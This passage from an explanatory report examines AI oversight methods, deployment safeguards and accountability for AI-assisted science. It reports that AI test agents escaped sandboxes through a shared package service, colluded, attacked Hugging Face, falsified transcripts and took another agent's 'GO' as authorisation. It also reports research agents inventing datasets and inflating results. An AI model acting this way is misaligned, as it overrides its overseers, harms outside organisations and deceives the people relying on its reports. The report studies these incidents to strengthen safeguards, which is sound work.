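The method suits repeated problems with a fixed list of possible answers, such as tracing software bugs to the team responsible. It estimates how often an AI system is right over many cases, so the ministry cannot use it to decide whether to trust one memorandum. Yin and colleagues accept that it may not apply to open-ended problems that nobody can turn into multiple-choice questions. The method also does not suit faults that arise from the interaction between fields, such as a chemical dose that is safe by itself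 but corrodes the pumps, because the chemist and the pump engineer might both truthfully say that nothing in their own field had failed.

### Tests with human judges

To find out whether AI help improves people's judgment, researchers need questions whose answers they can score. They usually choose questions that experts can answer but the participants cannot, and test whether AI help brings the participants up to the experts' level. This approach is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts.

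In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

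Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, using OpenAI models that are now several generations old. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with help from a model that got three of the four right. They were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its answer.

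Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs replicating. If it holds up, it would be useful for oversight, because a human judge matters most when the model is wrong.

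The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading the AI's answer to each one and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same AI. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, and the AI was again right 75% of the time. The quality of the list may partly explain why it didn't help, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would be useful to a non-expert.

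Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one detail of an answer may have taken that as support for the whole answer. Unlike automation bias, this can affect people who check carefully. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

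A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers did harm, but the comparison supports asking reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's answer.

The evidence for debate is mixed. Two earlier studies, by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. But the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so debate was compared with a weak alternative. Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its own side, with language models as the judges, and found no consistent overall advantage for debate, although judges did better with debate when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer.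 In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than they did after hearing a leading model argue for the answer it had chosen.

Debate also has to keep working as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 by pairing judges and debaters of different abilities. According to Recchia and colleagues, more capable judges won more often, while more capable debaters made no difference to the judges' success. But the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so the better judges may have known more of the answers, and the result may not show that judges can keep up with stronger debaters. A more demanding test would use harder questions as the debaters improved.

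Almost all of these tests use questions with known answers, and most offer only two or a few options. The results therefore provide little evidence about open-ended work, where the best answer may not be among the options. Practical experience is also limited. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight in production. Some companies may use it without saying so, but outsiders cannot learn from unpublished results.

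## Which safeguards should surround a system in use?

Expert review and debate help people judge an agent's answer, but an agent can do damage before it gives one. Deployment safeguards are technical or organisational measures that limit who may use a system and what it may do, and that let people monitor and stop it. Suppose a university laboratory asks a biological research agent why a vaccine loses strength in storage. Eight kinds of safeguard would apply to the task, roughly in this order.

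| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the user | Strangers using risky functions | A thief uses a trusted account, or the agent strays although its user means no harm |
| Limits on tools and data | The agent reading or changing things the task does not need | A permitted tool can do more than its owner realised |
| Isolation | The agent reaching outside systems | A shared service connects environments that should be separate |
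| Filters | Help with plainly dangerous requests | Each request looks harmless, or the filter blocks legitimate work |
| Monitoring | A dangerous plan continuing unnoticed | Nobody acts on the alert, or the record is false |
| Human approval | Irreversible mistakes | The approver lacks time or information, or the "approval" comes from another agent |
| Stopping | Further harm after someone finds a problem | Nobody knows who may stop the system, or copies keep running |
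| Notification | Victims remaining exposed | The message arrives late or goes to the wrong place |

Each layer of safeguards is meant to catch problems that the others miss. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* argues for this approach in biology, citing a classification of safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times. The incidents described here all happened during developers' own training or testing, which often lacks protections that customers get. They are therefore better evidence about how to isolate, monitor and stop agents than about how to check users.

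### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that some were impossible. Agents that could not make progress looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, gained access to the internet and attacked outside services.

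Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they count roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although each was supposed to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the hidden data, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

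Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began investigating after a separate security alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

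### Who may use which functions?

Under tiered access, a developer lets people use different functions depending on what it knows about them. This helps when the same request could come from a defender or an attacker. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask an AI system to find weaknesses in the hospital's network, so the wording of the request reveals little about its purpose.

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

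Anthropic does something similar in biology. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced filters that block a narrow range of requests related to biological and other weapons. It can exempt vetted customers whose legitimate work the filters would obstruct. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

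For the vaccine laboratory, a developer might confirm that the university exists, that the researcher works there and that the project has a responsible supervisor. These checks make casual misuse harder, but they do not show what an agent will do. Checking users more carefully would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because nobody had asked the agents to attack it. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

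A developer also cannot check the users of a model that anyone may download and run. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to become about as capable as the agents in the July incident. If that happens, restricting one company's model will delay some attackers, while others will use a different model.

### Limits on tools, data and connections

Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access it needs for a task. The vaccine agent might be allowed to read storage records and run statistical software, but not to order biological materials or write to outside laboratories. If it misunderstood the request, it could still produce a bad analysis but could not act on the results.

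It is hard to know what a permitted tool can do. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, so the company gave many of them the same credentials for an internal package service. In May the agents used those credentials to leave one another notes, without exploiting any flaw in the service. OpenAI had restricted what each agent was supposed to do but overlooked what the agents could do together by using access they already had.

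A sandbox isolates an agent in a separate virtual computer, where it can run code without affecting other systems. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the package service did, and the agents used it to get out of the sandboxes.

A second barrier helps only if it does not share a weakness with the first. If each fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. If both depend on the same service, a single fault could open them both. Running many agents increases the risk. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents working independently succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. That agent may then be able to tell the others.

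OpenAI has since required risky code to run in separate virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the wider computer cluster. It is also limiting which outside destinations research systems can reach. These measures should make a repeat less likely. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

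People can also set up a boundary incorrectly. In July 2026 Anadolu Agency reported (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*) that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and in August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

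Complete isolation is impractical for many research tasks. The vaccine agent needs recent papers, and a policy agent needs current statistics. A laboratory can offer stored copies of web pages or a short list of approved sites, but an agent limited to those sources may miss evidence that a person would have found.

### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is usually a separate model that examines a request or a draft answer and blocks it if it appears dangerous. It can stop an explicit request for help with a weapon before the main model replies. It is much less useful for ambiguous requests. For example, a question about how a virus enters a cell could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to cause harm.

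OpenAI switched off its cyber filters for ExploitGym because blocking the attempts would have prevented it from measuring what its models could do. This is a reasonable way to run a test, but the sandbox and the monitoring then have to contain whatever the filters would have stopped.

The agents in the test also lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives customers. In preliminary experiments after the breach, adding these cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. This suggests customers face a lower risk than the July incident alone would imply. But OpenAI designed the evaluation after it knew what had gone wrong, and the reduction may not be as large in other settings.

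### Why monitoring must follow the whole plan

The vaccine agent might retrieve a paper, summarise a dataset, compare genetic sequences, query a database and propose an experiment, all of which biologists do every day. But the work could gradually move from explaining why the vaccine weakens to planning a dangerous change in the virus it protects against, and a filter that examines each request separately could approve every step.

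Homeland Security Newswire recommends monitoring the agent's plan as it changes. The laboratory would record the original objective, each revision of the plan, and every tool the agent used and with what permissions. It would also record requests for more access, attempts to contact outsiders, and each human approval or refusal. A monitor could then check whether the next step still serves the original objective. A request for access to a restricted database might be normal on its own, but it deserves attention if the agent has just changed its objective and a supervisor has already refused it similar data.

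An agent's actions can reveal more as a sequence than they do individually, as when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Visiting either site was harmless, but a failed attempt to obtain restricted data followed by an attempt to get past limits at another agency would have been a good reason to pause the agent.

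When agents work together, monitoring each one separately may not be enough. At OpenAI, some agents looked for weaknesses, others searched for credentials, and others coordinated the work. Wijk and colleagues found agents risking their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. Someone who compared such an agent's actions only with its own assignment might have mistaken its contribution to an attack for a confused attempt at a test.

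OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the text that models produce while working through a problem. The company had monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the evaluations in the July incident. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would be a kind of failure that the monitor's designers had not seen.

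Records can also be wrong. Agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they acknowledge that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. A laboratory should therefore keep an independent record of what its instruments and networks did, somewhere the agent cannot edit it.

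False alarms limit how sensitive monitoring can be. Suppose 10 of 100,000 research projects are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous projects but flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch nine or ten dangerous projects and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Reviewers would soon expect every alarm to be false. They could concentrate on projects where the agent is about to take a consequential action outside the laboratory, such as placing an order, and not review ordinary reading and analysis.

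Detailed logs also expose unpublished ideas and commercial secrets. Homeland Security Newswire suggests keeping the logs for a limited time and restricting who can read them. It warns that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious could push researchers towards less accountable systems.

### Approval before an irreversible action

A laboratory can usually repeat a calculation, but it cannot recall an email or recover a unique sample that a robot has destroyed. When an action cannot be undone, the agent should prepare it and wait for a person to approve it. The approval request should explain what will happen, why the agent proposes it and which effects the laboratory could not undo.

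OpenAI's *auto-review* uses a second model to check actions that need special permission, so that people don't face constant requests. This model blocks risky actions or requires the user to confirm them. In preliminary tests on records from the July incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But no person would review a dangerous action that the model wrongly classifies as safe.

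The agent also has to know who is entitled to approve its actions. During the July incident, one agent hesitated because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but a permission system that agents cannot change would be a stronger safeguard.

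Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join it, but this did not protect Hugging Face because other agents carried on. No agent alerted a researcher, according to a National Law Review article on governing AI systems that help build their successors. A simple way for agents to report problems might help, provided that someone reads the reports.

### Who can stop the system?

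OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and gaining internet access they should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

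On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the package service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, removed credentials and repaired some of the weaknesses. But the leaders of the response still did not understand how important the message board was, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were communicating again. More alerts might not have prevented this, because staff had already seen important evidence and treated it as an ordinary security fault.

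Shutting everything down took time too. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests soon after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. An organisation needs to be able to list every running copy of a model to be sure it has stopped them all.

OpenAI's new procedure defines when staff must escalate a concern, which teams respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't have to prove that something is dangerous before stopping it. The company is also working on ways to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

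Financial firms must name the people who supervise their automated trading. The National Law Review article recommends the same for highly autonomous AI systems, with a senior person who has the authority to pause them. In the vaccine laboratory, the principal investigator could hold this role during the day, but someone with the same authority would need to be on call if the agent worked overnight. Both would also need a safe way to halt equipment, since cutting the power to a robot mid-experiment could create a new hazard.

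Agents should be able to stop as well. During the July incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had solved. A test that rewards only success gives an agent no reason to report that a task is broken. OpenAI is expanding its training to reward agents for identifying impossible tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Research agents should have the same options, because sometimes the correct finding is that the available data cannot answer the question.

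### Telling the people affected

Notifying the victim of a breach lets it close the weakness, preserve evidence and warn others. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face, and announced its involvement the next day, but Australia had to wait much longer to be notified.

The Medicare portal contained aggregate statistics, not patients' records. The agent obtained non-public material, including internal file names, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or login credentials. The access took place on 19 June, Australian time. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not know about it until OpenAI sent an email on 10 September, 83 days later.

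Documents released by Australia's parliament show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so at least 29 of the 83 days passed after the company knew about it. The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, where agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Better monitoring could have helped OpenAI discover the incident sooner, but a faster response from the agency would have required an emergency contact who answered immediately.

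OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Such checking has some value. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* reports that early statements also mentioned activity on three other Australian public sites, but later checks found that the agents had used those sites normally and seen only public information. A company can avoid much of this conflict between speed and accuracy by sending a short warning at once, labelling what is unconfirmed, and correcting the details later.

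The Australian government has permanently switched off the portal and is moving its public data to another site, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale*. OpenAI apologised and told a parliamentary inquiry that extra monitoring now lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet without authorisation. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

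On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one that asks the government to "consider" mandatory incident reporting with deadlines, though some headlines announced that Australia would require companies to report. The review created no new duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Companies still decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

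### What does restriction cost research?

The case for restricting an AI system's biological functions depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. If a system helped someone start an epidemic, withdrawing the model would not reverse the damage. A developer may therefore accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one serious misuse. Those refusals hinder people such as vaccine researchers and scientists studying outbreaks, who need some of the same knowledge as an attacker.

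Direct evidence of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory is limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The primary measure was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group 5.2% completed it, and in the internet-only group 6.6% did, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

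These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

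The result is evidence against the strongest claims that a chatbot in 2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It is much weaker evidence about current systems, because the trial ran from June to August 2025 with the models of that time. The trial also tested novices, while Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced attackers who may already have trained staff and equipment. No comparable laboratory trial has yet tested novices with 2026 models.

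Some protection can come from outside the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request, so a filter need not be the only barrier between an answer and a dangerous experiment. But this screening would not protect a hospital against a cyberattack, where an agent can cause harm without ordering any materials.

Tiered access can reduce the disruption to research if developers keep the restricted area narrow and decide applications quickly. A large university may have a compliance office to complete the forms, while a small laboratory in a poorer country may not, even if its work is just as legitimate. Developers should publish how many researchers apply, how long decisions take and how often appeals succeed. They should also test how many ordinary biology questions their filters block. Without those figures, a company that counts the dangerous requests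 it refuses cannot tell how much useful research it has also prevented.

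## Who is responsible for science done with AI?

Research institutions had ways to stop a dangerous or dishonest project long before they had AI agents. A funder can withhold money, a university can close a laboratory, and a journal can reject a paper. But most of these bodies decide at fixed points, based on a plan or a manuscript, and an agent can change its plan many times between those points.

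Suppose the university's vaccine laboratory wins a public grant to find out why its vaccine, which contains a live, weakened virus, loses strength in storage. The agent reads the literature, analyses storage records and proposes tests at different temperatures. Halfway through, it concludes that the virus is unstable and proposes altering its genes to make it hardier. Seven people or bodies could stop the work, including the principal investigator, the scientist leading the project.

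| Who | What they can stop | What they review now | What they could miss when the plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | The money | The proposal, then progress reports | A new direction taken between reports |
| Principal investigator | Any step | The team's daily work | A step in a long plan that nobody reads |
| University | The project and the use of its facilities | Compliance with grant terms and, in US life sciences, the risk of misuse | A risk that appears after the first assessment |
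| Ethics board | Research on people or their data | Consent, privacy and risks to participants | A new use of data the laboratory already holds |
| Biosafety committee | Work with hazardous organisms or altered genes | The organism, the genetic change and the containment | An alteration that looks like a small adjustment |
| Laboratory operator | The physical run | Materials, equipment and instructions | The purpose of an ordinary-looking procedure |
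| Journal | Publication | The manuscript | Abandoned analyses and unreported steps |

Existing rules often cover such a change. In the United States, researchers who study people need the ethics board's approval before they change the study, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants. A biosafety committee also expects to hear about a new genetic alteration before the work begins. These rules only work if somebody recognises that the change needs approval. A virologist who decides to alter a virus knows she has started a different kind of experiment, but an AI agent may list the same decision as step 340 of a plan to improve storage, and the principal investigator may approve it along with a dozen temperature changes without noticing the difference.

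Ethics boards also face a problem with consent to use data. Volunteers may have agreed to let the laboratory use their blood results for a study of storage. King finds it particularly hard to say whether such consent also lets researchers add the data to a general scientific model, which others may use for purposes nobody can foresee.

King argues that responsibility should depend on who controlled the action, who knew of the risk or could have foreseen it, who could have prevented the harm, and who had a formal duty to do so. He thinks it is too simple to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything the system does, because the model's developer may know of a weakness that users cannot see, or a university may approve a system without arranging proper supervision.

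### Authors and disclosure

Journals want a person to be responsible for every paper. King explains that publishers generally refuse to list AI systems as authors because an author has to approve the work and accept responsibility for it, which software cannot do. An AI system cannot lose a professional licence or compensate someone harmed by its mistake. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has also said since 2023 that AI systems should not be listed as authors.

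Disclosure rules vary more. The committee asks authors to declare AI use in both the cover letter and the paper. *Nature* asks them to document in the methods section any use of a language model other than for copy-editing. Among AI conferences, NeurIPS 2025 required a declaration only if a language model was an important, original or non-standard part of the research method, while ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use, including polishing prose.

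Reviewers cannot enforce these rules by reading the manuscript. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes four papers by "Carl", an AI system built by the company Autoscience Institute, that went through double-blind review for an AI conference. Reviewers accepted three without knowing that Carl was not a person. The papers had varying amounts of human help, so they are weak evidence of what Carl can do alone, but they show that a paper largely written by AI can meet a conference's standard. Because double-blind review hides the author's identity, the conference organisers have to ask who or what did the work.

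Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested The AI Scientist-v2 and another research system, Agent Laboratory. They had deliberately added errors to a dataset, which made very high accuracy impossible, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%. Both systems sometimes seemed to invent a dataset, analyse it, and report that they had used the original. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper is unlikely to notice this. Shah proposes that journals and conferences inspect the system's logs and code. Few could do this now, because most developers in Ding and colleagues' disclosure audit published neither random seeds nor execution traces.

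Invented references are much easier to catch, but reviewers miss those too. In *Computers can help us to do science, but they can't understand it*, Oxford astrophysicist Stevance reports that NeurIPS accepted papers containing more than 100 citations to work that does not exist. The conference's board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the content of those papers was not necessarily invalid. Stevance calls this a "who cares" attitude.

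The board is right that an invented reference does not prove an experiment wrong, but an editor who finds one has good reason to ask for the data and code. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute, so authors who skipped that check may also have skipped harder ones.

King wants papers to include a machine contribution statement that names the system and its version and describes what it did. More important contributions would need more detail, so proposing the central hypothesis would need more than correcting spelling. The system would also have a permanent identity that other papers could cite, but human authors would still guarantee the work. Naming the version matters because, as Stevance points out, a company can withdraw a model or replace it with one that gives different results. Readers would know what the laboratory used, but the statement couldn't help them repeat the work if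 the model no longer existed.

### The enzyme dispute

A September 2026 dispute shows why scientists need records of how an AI system reached a result. Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The company's scientists gave its agents five examples of these enzymes and told them to search databases of genetic sequences for more, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Scripps News) reports that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting.

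One AI agent found that some viruses that infect bacteria have a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Anthropic has not established what the new system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said he had been studying the same enzymes since 2022. He and his colleagues had not published their findings, but they had used Claude for years and shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. He asked whether Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

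NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic accepted that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed as new only its recognition of the pattern beside it. Mestre says his team found that pattern more than a year earlier. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others in the field had known of Mestre's work for years. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed for a patent on a group of enzymes that included his. King recommends searching patents as well as papers before claiming that a discovery is new. Such a search might have found the enzymes, though not necessarily the pattern.

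It is harder to tell whether the agents reached the result independently. They used data from a 2022 experiment that Mestre's team had also analysed, and Mestre found the resemblance striking. But two groups that search public data for the same kind of enzyme can easily reach the same result, and he accepts that it may be a coincidence. The New York Times reviewed messages and other material that seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved in his research. That makes his account of sharing the work more credible, but it does not show that the information reached the agents, and NDTV found no established evidence that it did.

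Anthropic also said that its AI had taken the first steps of the discovery "on its own". People had chosen the enzyme family and supplied the examples, and they later ran the laboratory experiments. King would judge a system's autonomy from a record of what people contributed, rather than from the developer's description. Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts. Those prompts and the agents' logs would show which data the agents retrieved and how they chose the candidate. Only the training records could show whether the model had already learned about Mestre's work. Without such records, the argument over the Navier–Stokes proof also remained unresolved. An independent investigator could examine both sets of records without making Mestre's unpublished work public.

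King would give an AI system scientific credit if the evidence showed that it had contributed something essential, such as the decisive hypothesis or experiment. Patent law is stricter. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an AI system cannot be an inventor, and the US patent office also requires inventors to be human. Companies therefore have conflicting incentives, because they may want to advertise a discovery as the work of AI but, for a patent, need to show that an employee conceived it. A detailed record made during the research would make it harder to make both claims.

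Researchers also have to decide what to share with AI systems. King advises against giving unpublished manuscripts to outside systems without authorisation and adequate security. Mestre is ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models, but he could face the same question with another company's model unless his university secures clear terms for the use of his data.

### Laboratories that run experiments automatically

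In the NAS/NAE/NAM Working Group's *Perspectives on AI from Across the Disciplines*, the chemist Joseph Francisco asks whether the AI, the user or the journal is accountable if AI writes a chemical procedure that nobody has validated. A novice who followed it could get hurt. On King's principle, the user and the journal would each answer for what they could have checked. Before publishing the procedure, for instance, a journal could ask whether anyone had carried it out.

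In a cloud laboratory, researchers send instructions over the internet and robots run the experiment. Some scientists kept working this way during the 2020 lockdowns, according to Mint's *Regulation please*. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. The US national laboratories Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley have built automated materials laboratories controlled by AI.

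Remote work splits the knowledge needed for oversight. The vaccine researchers' university knows why they want an experiment but may never see the machines, and the cloud laboratory's operator may know only what the robots will do. If the agent changes the purpose of the work and sends another routine-looking set of instructions, neither institution has an obvious reason to object. The operator could require each request to state its purpose and the approval it relies on, and refuse any that fall outside that approval.

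King is mainly concerned that one system may combine scientific knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical execution. A model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous once it can order materials and run a robot. He recommends limits on automatic purchasing, human approval for high-risk experiments, and physical interlocks that work independently of the software. For example, a switch that cuts off a heater at a fixed temperature protects the laboratory even if the agent has misread the instructions. King also warns that attackers could ruin years of research by subtly changing temperatures or chemical concentrations.

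Mint calls for regulation of AI-controlled laboratories, but the EU's AI Act leaves many of them out. Article 2 exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so the Act's human oversight requirements do not apply to software built only to run a research laboratory. Ordinary safety law still applies. For example, British and EU laws on genetically modified micro-organisms require a risk assessment before contained work begins, as well as official consent for the riskiest work. They apply to both private and public laboratories, whether a person or an AI agent proposed the experiment.

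### Research that could be misused

US biosecurity rules, by contrast, depend largely on who pays for the research. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which led to a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its first notices under the order within days, and a June notice covered ending or suspending such projects. The full rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026 and released eight days later.

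The earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy is instead based on the possible consequences of the research. Research falls under the ban if it involves a biological agent, could have significant negative consequences for society, and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of several listed outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful, transmissible or stable.

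The vaccine laboratory's new plan would make a virus more stable. The ban does not automatically apply, because a more stable vaccine virus may pose little danger to society. Under a policy that looks at consequences, someone at the university has to judge how dangerous the virus would be, and checking whether it is on a list is not enough.

According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a university that receives federal money for life sciences must assess all its proposed and current research in the field, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year. If a project might fall under the ban, the university and the funding agency must review its risks and benefits, and an independent government-wide body must also review the project. An institution that violates the policy can lose its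 funding, become ineligible for up to five years and face claims that it defrauded the government.

The policy is less strict about computer work. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* explains that the policy covers such work if it results in a biological agent that meets the definition. Purely computational research is otherwise allowed, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

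This spares much harmless modelling from review. It also means that an agent could design a dangerous organism before the ban applied. The design may be the most dangerous product of the project, and someone could send the file to a laboratory with no federal funding.

Critics object that the policy may also stop useful work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concerns among infectious disease experts that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to the article, the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria that both experts and AI reviewers could apply. Clearer criteria would help two universities reach the same decision about the same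 experiment, though the committees would still have to learn of any changes to it.

A later president could also revise the policy. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a committee sent to the full U.S. Senate in September 2025, would instead create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law.

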